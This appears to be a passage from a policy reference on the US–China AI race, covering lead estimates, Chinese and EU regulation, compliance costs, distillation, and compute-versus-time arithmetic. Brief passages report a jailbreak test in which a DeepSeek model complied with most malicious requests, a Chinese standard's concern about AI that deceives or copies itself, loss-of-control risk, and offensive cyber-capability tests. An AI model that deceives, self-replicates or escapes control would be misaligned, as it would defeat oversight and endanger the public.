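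A calculation shows why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be enough. Suppose one country is six months behind another. If AI's abilities double every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable.

Abiri replies that leads in AI have disappeared quickly so far. On a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps shrank even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.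 He gives several reasons, including cheaper training, openly published models and researchers who change employers.

The test scores exaggerate how fast China caught up. When the leader nears full marks on a test, the gap has to shrink even if the leader is still improving at things the test doesn't measure. The figures are also well over a year old. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead, and attributed China's ability to stay that close to smuggled chips, computers rented overseas and distillation. If that is right, a government could extend the lead by closing these routes.

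Abiri offers strong evidence against the idea that leads last by themselves, but it is of little use for predicting what would happen once AI did most AI research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and a prominent critic of the race narrative, accepts that such a change is plausible. It might not give the leader total dominance, however, because spies could steal the leader's methods and new weapons would still have to be manufactured and procured. The political scientist James Fearon also argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent.

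A short lead can be valuable even if it doesn't bring dominance. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos in April 2026, and according to Anthropic, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to find those flaws and break into American systems. The benefit came from giving defenders the model before everyone else, which the June executive order also tries to arrange. So in cybersecurity, a modest delay before public release can be a way of using a lead.

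### Whether China is racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish general competition in AI from a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and doubt that China has joined that race. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't find Chinese leaders publicly talking or acting as if they were trying to build superintelligence first. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that Americans created almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying based on that story comes from technology companies, which benefit from it.

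China's economic policy offers some evidence that its government does not believe a lead of a few months in AI would decide the future. Its AI+ Initiative promotes the use of AI throughout industry and government. When Nvidia got permission to sell H200 chips to China, officials there reportedly discouraged companies from buying them. A government that held that belief would probably have taken every good chip it could get.

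But China may have made the H200 decision because it is willing to accept slower progress now to be in a stronger position later. It wants to stop depending on American suppliers, and its own chipmakers need customers. Discouraging purchases may also have hurt its AI companies less than it seems. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

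Those who believe China is racing, or soon will be, point to its leaders' statements and military plans. Abiri, who rejects the argument that regulation would hand China the lead, quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2025, Xi called AI a strategic technology, though he also spoke of "unprecedented risks". Anthropic says that China has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that its military already buys commercial AI systems. According to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite, Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) the company's primary objective. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China would be a formidable opponent "if and when" its government mobilised.

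Most of this evidence fits both views. China clearly wants to be a leading AI power, and at least one of its companies wants general AI. There is much less evidence that the government has organised a national effort to build superintelligence before the United States. But if such a project were secret, its absence from public speeches would prove little.

The rival argument only requires that China keep going when the United States slows down. Even without racing, China would overtake the United States if the American pause lasted long enough. Whether China is racing matters more for how much time the United States has to work on safety, and for whether an American sprint would provoke a Chinese one. Rendall and colleagues worry most about provocation. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is seeking permanent dominance, they may feel forced to race even if they hadn't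 planned to.

Sacks's "Obviously not" was wrong if he meant that China doesn't regulate its AI companies. Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they assessed it under China's 2023 rules on generative AI. But later models often passed within weeks, and officials had already dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules. Because the rules exempt unreleased research, they can delay a product but do little to slow the training of more capable models. The third premise is therefore fairly strong for training.

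Abiri's title refers to both governments relaxing their rules because each fears that the other will. His evidence is stronger for the United States, where officials and companies give this reason openly. He concedes that outsiders have to infer China's reasons from speeches and successive drafts of regulations.

### Weighing the lost lead against the danger

The fourth premise requires comparing two bad outcomes, and the model's values give a rough way to do so. Suppose a rival's success is half as bad as a disaster, so *e* = 0.5. A rule that cuts the chance of disaster by two percentage points is then worth having unless it raises the rival's chance of winning by more than four points. If *e* is only 0.1, that threshold rises to 20 points. Supporters and opponents of regulation can disagree about *e* even when they accept the same facts about chips and test scores.

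Anthropic offers serious reasons for giving *e* a high value. The Chinese government already uses AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang, and better systems could let it control people with the cooperation of fewer police officers and officials.

The comparison so far assumes that the rival's AI would be as safe as the leader's, which Anthropic also disputes. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These tests measure resistance to misuse, so they don't show whether a Chinese developer would be more likely to lose control of a very powerful system, but they weaken the assumption that the danger would be the same if China took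 the lead.

On the other side, Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of racing:

- The United States could race and still lose.
- The race could start a war. Each side might hand more military decisions to AI, misjudge the other's strength, or attack before its rival gained a decisive advantage. Both are nuclear powers, and Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, is already a source of tension.
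- People could lose control of superintelligent AI altogether, whichever country built it.

The third risk, loss of control, is the most damaging to the rival argument because winning the race doesn't remove it. Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. An AI powerful enough to disarm a nuclear state would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, so those who expect a lead to bring such power have the most reason to want careful testing before anyone builds it.

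Aschenbrenner answers that if the United States were ahead, it could slow down at the critical moment and offer its rivals a deal. Rendall and colleagues find this optimistic. China would have to refrain from attacking first as it watched the United States approach superintelligence, and the American government would have to want to use its lead for safety, which they doubt the Trump administration would. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

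Their own case is strongest if superintelligence is possible fairly soon, which is disputed. If AI is a more ordinary technology, a race carries much less risk of extinction, but a lead also brings much less power, so losing a few months would be more like losing market share than losing a war.

Abiri makes a case against racing that depends less on superintelligence. He argues that deregulation makes a country more vulnerable to disinformation and cyberattacks, and later to biological weapons, because it removes the checks that would make AI harder to misuse. Rules for American companies would give only partial protection, since an attacker could still download a Chinese open-weight model and remove its safeguards. But they would at least keep the most capable American models from making attacks easier.

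Some safety measures avoid the trade-off between safety and speed almost entirely. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share methods for preventing it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could fund and publish similar work on controlling AI without slowing its own developers, though some of it might also help a rival build more capable systems.

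## Does regulation slow AI developers down?

Rules can slow an AI developer in several ways. Paperwork and safety tests take up staff and computing power. A company waiting for official approval loses sales and user feedback, though its engineers can carry on with the next model. A limit on training delays the next model itself, so it shrinks a country's lead the most. Most of the evidence is about paperwork and release rules, because governments have hardly tried to limit domestic training.

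### What China requires before a chatbot goes public

China is a good test of whether regulation slows AI developers. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, calls the country's AI regulations of the past four years the most extensive and burdensome in the world.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), wrote most of China's AI rules. According to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), the CAC began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news or video feed. Companies had to register these algorithms and give users some control over them. In January 2023, rules on synthetic media, meaning pictures, sound and video that AI creates or alters, required labels on such content. Officials feared that personalised feeds would crowd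 out approved news and that people would believe convincing fakes.

China's rules on generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, place the heaviest burden on developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft of April 2023 would have made companies ensure that all their training data and all their models' answers were true and accurate, which nobody could do. Scholars objected in print, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires only "effective measures" to make training data more accurate. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that officials also removed the word "develops" from the description of who must comply.

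*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through registration to describe how it worked in China in 2024. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. If the public will use the product, the company must also submit its own test results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords, and give officials accounts so that they can test the model themselves. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. Officials can therefore keep a public chatbot offline until they are satisfied, so the process is in effect a licence. Products for businesses usually face less scrutiny.

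The tests come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 adopted a national-standard version in April 2025.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to sensitive questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
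| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked partly by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks, which include inciting people to overthrow the state, age discrimination and copyright infringement. Because refusals are limited, a company can't pass by making its model refuse every awkward question. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* concludes that political censorship is the core of the standard. Under the 2024 text, companies should also watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but the text includes no test for these dangers.

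### The wait in 2023

Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, five and a half months later. In July, Ye (2023), a Reuters journalist, reported that China had almost 80 AI models but no chatbot open to the public, while ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users. An analyst at the bank Nomura told Ye that companies could not test their products on a large scale. Questions from many users expose mistakes that a company's own testers miss. Sheehan adds that some companies gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

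Unsettled rules seem to have caused more of this wait than the tests did. The interim measures took effect on 15 August, and The Star's *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023) reports the first approvals 16 days later. Baidu had spent most of the five and a half months waiting for officials to decide what they wanted. TC260 published its final test standard only the following February. America's understaffed testers could cause the same kind of delay if their tests became compulsory.

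Approvals then became routine. The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives a running total of 796 by the end of February 2026. These totals do not show how long each company waited. They also leave out models that have gone through several rounds of changes without approval, because officials publish only the successful applications.

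### Catching up under regulation

When the generative AI rules took effect, China's best models were far behind the American ones, and Sheehan writes that the gap seemed likely to grow. By early 2025, DeepSeek's models could compete with the leading American ones. Sheehan thinks policy matters much less than money, researchers and computing power, all of which China had enough of, and he does not claim that regulation helped China catch up. He does credit China's method of regulating, which was to issue narrow rules quickly, revise them often and leave the details to technical standards that companies help to write. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) all helped to draft the TC260 standard, so they probably found it easier to meet.

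This is good evidence that a country can test models before release and stay competitive. China's rules require far more of developers than the voluntary American scheme of June 2026 does.

The strongest objection to citing China's success is that its AI rules exempt unreleased research and mostly govern what chatbots tell the public. That success is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under a law requiring a licence for each large training run.

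However, the rules do affect the training data of models meant for the public. A company must filter that data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* argues that this narrows what a model can learn and probably makes it less capable. DeepSeek's results suggest that any loss is small in subjects like mathematics and programming, where few useful texts are politically sensitive. Measuring the loss would require training the same model on filtered and unfiltered data, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

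Chinese AI developers might have caught up sooner without regulation, so their growth under it doesn't show that regulation was harmless. They also had advantages over the same years, including American chips bought before the export controls and American models they could learn from through distillation.

The timing of the rules also makes the comparison harder. Carnegie Endowment finds that China's leaders tighten control over technology companies when they feel strong and relax it when they feel behind. Strict rules would therefore tend to coincide with successful companies even if the rules did damage. Officials softened the 2023 draft because of ChatGPT's release and a weak economy, so they evidently believed the original version would hold their companies back. Zhang, in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, thinks the softened rules were too light to deter large companies.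 China caught up under those lighter rules, so its record can't show how the original draft would have affected its companies.

China has kept adding controls since then, some of which affect development more directly. Carnegie Endowment cites reports that provincial officials screen DeepSeek's potential investors and have told recruiters not to approach its staff, and that some employees have handed in their passports. In October 2026, the government proposed export controls on the weights and source code of its most advanced models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* predicts that the controls would hamper developers, although the proposal exempts open-source technology.

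### When the limit is on computing power

American rules are the clearest recent case of a government slowing Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November 2026, says Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

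People familiar with the two companies gave two reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, and since 19 November the United States has required licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement starts at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a fortieth of the number needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months.

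VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects blocked distillation and a shortage of computing power to slow different stages of training. Blocked distillation would slow the later rounds, which improve an existing model, so its effect would come sooner than that of a computing shortage. The shortage would delay the first and largest round, which produces a new flagship.

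Most of this is a forecast. Some data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case. The company sources are anonymous, and Chinese employees may find it safer to blame Washington than their own regulator. Still, none of the sources blamed the CAC's rules for delays, which fits Sheehan's view that computing power matters more than content rules. The same evidence suggests that a government could severely slow its own developers by rationing the computing power they train on.

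### Why Europe has so few frontier developers

Europe fell behind in AI before the laws that people usually blame for it took effect. Opponents of regulation often point out that Europe has strict technology laws and only one well-known independent developer of large models, Mistral in Paris. But the AI Act dates only from 2024, well after ChatGPT's release. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older, but it has applied only since 2018, four years after Google bought DeepMind, then Europe's most promising AI company.

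DeepMind's sale points to a shortage of capital. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported to the European Commission in 2024 that the EU raises about 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States. Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025 was one of Europe's largest technology investments, but the four biggest American spenders together plan to invest about that much every day in 2026.

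High electricity prices and a divided market make the problem worse in Europe. Draghi found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which discourages building large data centres. A start-up that wants to sell across the EU must also deal with 27 legal systems and many languages. Draghi found that close to 30% of Europe's most valuable start-ups from 2008 to 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

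He also blamed regulation, counting about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators. Regulation is therefore one cause, but it seems unlikely to be the main one. Britain and Japan are outside the EU and have no law like the AI Act, yet neither has an independent company that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic. A single European law can even help a company if it replaces 27 national ones.

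European rules have delayed some releases. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about four weeks. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the EU nearly four months after its American launch. The delays held back European customers and businesses, but both companies kept training models. Such rules can put a country behind in using AI without slowing foreign developers.

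In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, after the technical standards companies needed were late and businesses complained about the cost. The EU thereby conceded that its timetable was unworkable and that compliance costs could hurt competitiveness, but not that rules for frontier developers had caused Europe's lag. The duties for general-purpose models remained in force.

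### What studies of other industries have measured

Economists have better data on older rules, because they can compare many companies before and after a law or on either side of a legal threshold.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French labour law, which places much heavier duties on companies once they employ 50 people and so gives a company with 49 a reason to stop growing. They measured innovation by patent applications, in a sample of 182,347 companies according to IDP's *Regulation and Innovation*. They found fewer innovating companies just below the threshold than the general pattern would predict. Companies just below the threshold also increased their patenting less than others did when demand for their products grew.

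In the working-paper version, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. Four-fifths of the loss came from companies doing less research, and the rest from the rules' effect on the number and size of companies. The rules reduced small improvements but caused no measurable loss of major inventions. Aghion and colleagues stress that they measured only the harm, so the rules could still be worthwhile if people value job security highly enough.

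AI laws have thresholds too, but they probably discourage growth much less. A company wouldn't turn away customers to keep its revenue below $500 million just to avoid publishing a safety framework. A developer might stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations, but the leading ones intend to go far past that. The French result came from an economy with thousands of companies near the threshold, whereas there are only about five frontier developers, all of them large.

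Studies of the GDPR found bigger effects. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the disappearance of about a third of the apps to the law, and found that the number of new apps fell by half. They estimate that in the long run the law reduces both app use and the benefit people get from apps by about a third.

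The law seems to have prevented some useful products. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, and the surviving ones did collect less personal data. The estimates depend heavily on comparing the store before and after the law, so other changes Google made in those years could account for part of the drop.

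*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares young technology companies in the EU with American ones. After GDPR took effect, the EU companies made about 18% fewer deals with investors relative to the American ones, and the average deal was about 40% smaller. The study covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly officials would enforce the law.

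The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, including a one-person app developer who cannot afford a lawyer. Its effects are therefore a better guide to rules on everyday uses of AI than to laws on frontier developers, which mostly exempt small companies. But they suggest that extending the full duties of the frontier laws to start-ups could be costly.

### Estimates of what compliance costs

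In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that the AI Act would add a 17% overhead to AI spending. It took the figure from a study for the European Commission. The study's researchers objected that 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only if a company wasn't already doing any of the required work. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk. If spending is spread evenly among systems, the average overhead would be at most about 1% to 2.5%.

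For laws on frontier developers, the best-known estimate comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who favours AI safety rules. He considers laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and calculates their cost in several steps:

1. By his estimate, METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year.
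2. A large company pays higher salaries, so he allows $25 million for it to do similar work.
3. He expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, which makes the testing at most a thousandth of the total.
4. People at AI companies told him that paperwork, staff and delay cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% of training costs overall.
5. He adds another 1% for the demands he expects next, such as outside audits and technology that reports where chips are.

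Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much total computing power as China. If training costs 2% more and budgets stay the same, it can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times.

He also equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, his figures can be converted into delays.

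| Added cost of training | Remaining advantage in computing | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, Alexander's main estimate | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10%, if he is wrong by a large factor | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Ten separate rules that each add 10% | 3.9 times | 5 to 10 months |

Alexander allows for the second and third possibilities but replies that chip sales matter far more. He cites an IFP projection that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in newly added computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. That is a fair point about priorities, but a country could make the mistake of selling the chips and also lose ground through regulation.

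The cost of training is a weak point in his estimate. One percent of $25 billion is $250 million, but if compliance costs that much for a $2.5 billion training run, the share rises to 10%. Some compliance costs, such as computing power for tests, grow with the size of the run, but legal and reporting work costs about the same for any developer. A smaller company that has just crossed the legal threshold would therefore spend the largest share of its budget on compliance. The 1% figure comes from informal conversations with an unknown number of people, and no developer seems to have published what SB 53 has cost it since January 2026.

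Delay is also hard to express as a share of training costs. If a developer waits 30 days for a test result, the direct expense may be trivial, but its customers get the model a month later. The wait slows research only if staff cannot use the model internally or start the next one. Alexander's figure covers laws that require disclosure and testing, so it doesn't apply to proposals for licensing or pausing a training run.

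Some rules might even help a country stay ahead. Alexander argues that SB 53 pushes companies to protect their model weights, which makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. The effect may be modest, since the law lets developers choose their own security measures. Tracking where chips are would do more, because it would help officials find the smuggled chips that Chinese developers train on.

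## How large is the US lead over China, and what would a slowdown cost?

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. An American slowdown would shrink that lead, but how much depends on where China's progress comes from. Chinese developers learn from American models and train on American chips, so slower American progress would probably slow them down too.

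### Six measurements

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has compared Chinese models with American ones and, in a later analysis, open-weight models with closed ones. The British AI Security Institute has made its own estimate for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, assessed one leading Chinese model in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

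Stanford's AI Index compares scores instead of dates (Caixin Global, 2026). A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis also estimates how far behind China would be if it couldn't learn from American work.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months, or 8 index points |
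| AI Security Institute | Open-weight models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Stanford, March 2026 | Scores of the top American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 if China could not follow closely |

The two Epoch averages differ partly because they cover different years. The first includes 2023, when China was much further behind. The second compares open with closed models, so it leaves out any Chinese model with private weights.

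The measured lead can also change suddenly when a new model is released. In Epoch's data, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, when the best American model had 157.7. According to a third Epoch AI analysis, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 6.1-point gap was equivalent to about five months. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, widening the gap to more than six and a half months. The error range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than either gap.

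Stanford's 2.7% gap can't be converted into months. Abiri's leaderboard figure for February 2025 was 1.7%, so if both numbers come from the same leaderboard, the gap has grown slightly. Leaderboard votes can be a poor guide to how models perform on harder work. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, took first place on a leaderboard for website code, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

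Kimi K3 also did much worse than the leading American models in cybersecurity. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the results of tests that the British and American institutes ran together in July. One test gave each model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scored how far it got towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

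In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get from them.

DeepSeek disputes results like these. It presents V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in February and March 2026, which would put it less than three months behind. CAISI placed the model nearer to GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it found V4 Pro almost level with the best American models in mathematics. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI is part of the department that promotes American exports, but the joint tests with Britain also found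 Chinese models well behind.

CAISI thinks the gap is widening, while the British institute's figures show it narrowing. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the model was probably six months behind and added that "the months are denser now". When progress speeds up, a lead can get shorter in months while the difference in ability grows. A seven-month gap is about 8 index points at a rate of 14 points a year, but only 3.5 at the 6 points a year that Epoch found for models without step-by-step reasoning.

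Release dates understate the American lead, because American developers often use their best models internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk estimates that this adds about two months. That would make the lead about nine months, the top of the six-to-nine-month range that David Sacks gave in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

All of these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The cost of a slowdown depends on the forward-looking gap, which is how long China would need to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap can only be forecast, and it could be longer than seven months if China is short of chips, or shorter if China can copy American work.

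### How a follower gains from the leader

Distillation can copy a stronger model's answers, any reasoning the model shows and, in programming, its actions, such as which files it edits and which tests it runs. Because a computer can check whether code works, a developer can then improve its own model by trial and error without the original's reasoning.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude this way and attributed about 13 million of them to the developer MiniMax. In September, it accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million. Outsiders largely have to trust these numbers because Anthropic holds the logs needed to verify them.

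ChinaTalk borrows the cycling term *drafting* for everything a developer gains by staying close behind a leader. Some companies sell specialised training data and practice tasks, which a follower can buy far more cheaply by waiting a few months. Followers also read published research, hire staff and sometimes steal secrets. Epoch AI adds that just knowing something is possible helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

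IFP has made the main estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese developers. It estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese competitors, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. It calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past. It then estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, partly based on experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of drafting behind American developers is somewhat larger.

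*AI Distillation Attacks*, by IAPS, a think tank that wants the government to act against distillation, reports some disagreement about how well distillation works. A stronger model's answers can mix badly with what the weaker model has already learned, and they may not help with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that now produces many of the gains. thezvi thinks Kimi K3 learned from Claude, but that this is nowhere near a full explanation of its quality.

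The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months looks more like repeated copying than independent invention. A steady lag is weak evidence of copying, because two countries that expand their computing at the same rate, one always with several times as much as the other, would also stay a steady number of months apart without any copying.

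American developers now try to block distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says these defences have reduced the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

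### What computing power is worth in months

A simple model can put a price on a slowdown. The figures here are this reference's own arithmetic. Suppose that the computing used to train frontier models grows by a factor *g* each year, and that ability rises with the logarithm of computing, so each doubling brings the same improvement. A developer whose computing falls by a factor *k* then loses this much time:

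months lost = 12 × ln *k* / ln *g*

If computing power grows fivefold a year, halving it causes a delay of 12 × ln 2 / ln 5, or about 5 months. A nine-to-one advantage in computing power equals a lead of 12 × ln 9 / ln 5, or about 16 months.

This version assumes that all progress comes from increased computing. If better algorithms also make each operation three times as useful every year, a year of progress is equivalent to 15 times as much computing, and any given increase in computing is worth fewer months of progress.

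| Change or advantage | Computing grows fivefold a year, algorithms stay the same | Algorithms also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cuts computing by a quarter, once | 2 months lost | 1 month lost |
| Leader halves computing, once | 5 months lost | 3 months lost |
| Leader's computing doesn't grow for a year | 12 months lost | 7 months lost |
| Advantage of 3.5 to 1 | 9 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
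| Advantage of 5.3 to 1 | 12 months ahead | 7 months ahead |
| Advantage of 9 to 1 | 16 months ahead | 10 months ahead |
| Advantage of 16 to 1 | 21 months ahead | 12 months ahead |

The last column comes close to IFP's figure of 13 months for an advantage of 16 to 1. One-off cuts lose fairly little time in either column because the developer keeps growing from a lower level. A freeze loses more time with every month it lasts, and a long one would use up any lead.

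The ratios in the table measure different things. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing at 74% and China's at 14%, or 5.3 to 1. The research group Forethought also compares whole countries in its 9 to 1 figure, but it estimates that one leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much computing as a Chinese counterpart.

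Usually one company trains a model on its own computers, so 3.5 to 1 may be the best ratio for predicting which country has the best model. Assuming no copying, that ratio implies a lead of six to nine months, which is close to the measured lead. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months without drafting therefore depends heavily on using a ratio of 16 to 1, and looks more like an upper estimate.

Several things could change these results. More chips for China would change the ratio, and doubling China's computing would shrink the US lead as much as halving US computing. National totals include chips that serve customers, which a government project could switch to training. A cut in computing would also mean researchers could run fewer experiments, so algorithms would improve more slowly and the US would lose more of its lead than the last column shows.

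Automated AI research would change the model most, because progress would no longer have to follow the logarithm of computing power. A three-month delay could then mean losing far more ability than it does today. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, worries that Chinese developers get closer to automated research with each generation of American models they copy. The Chinese developer MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

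### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown. In one, the government restricts what goes into research, for example by limiting developers' computing power or their use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk concludes that this would give up "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it. Halving computing power would set American developers back 3 to 5 months, leaving 2 to 4 months of a seven-month lead even if China didn't slow down at all. China probably would slow down, because American developers would produce less for it to copy. It would also find passing the US harder than catching up, because it would have to make the next advances itself with much less computing power.

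In ChinaTalk's other case, developers keep building at full speed but run longer safety tests before releasing each model. Suppose publicly available American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, Chinese developers would be six months further behind without distillation and similar methods, and American developers start delaying each release by an extra six months. The public gap shrinks to one month at first. But Chinese developers have no new American models to copy during the delay, and if they fall back by the full six months, the public gap returns to seven. The best American model, still unreleased, would then be about 13 months ahead.

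This result depends on how much copying helps China. If copying saves China only two months, the public gap settles at about three months instead of seven. Holding models back would also do little against theft or gossip, since both can happen before a model is released.

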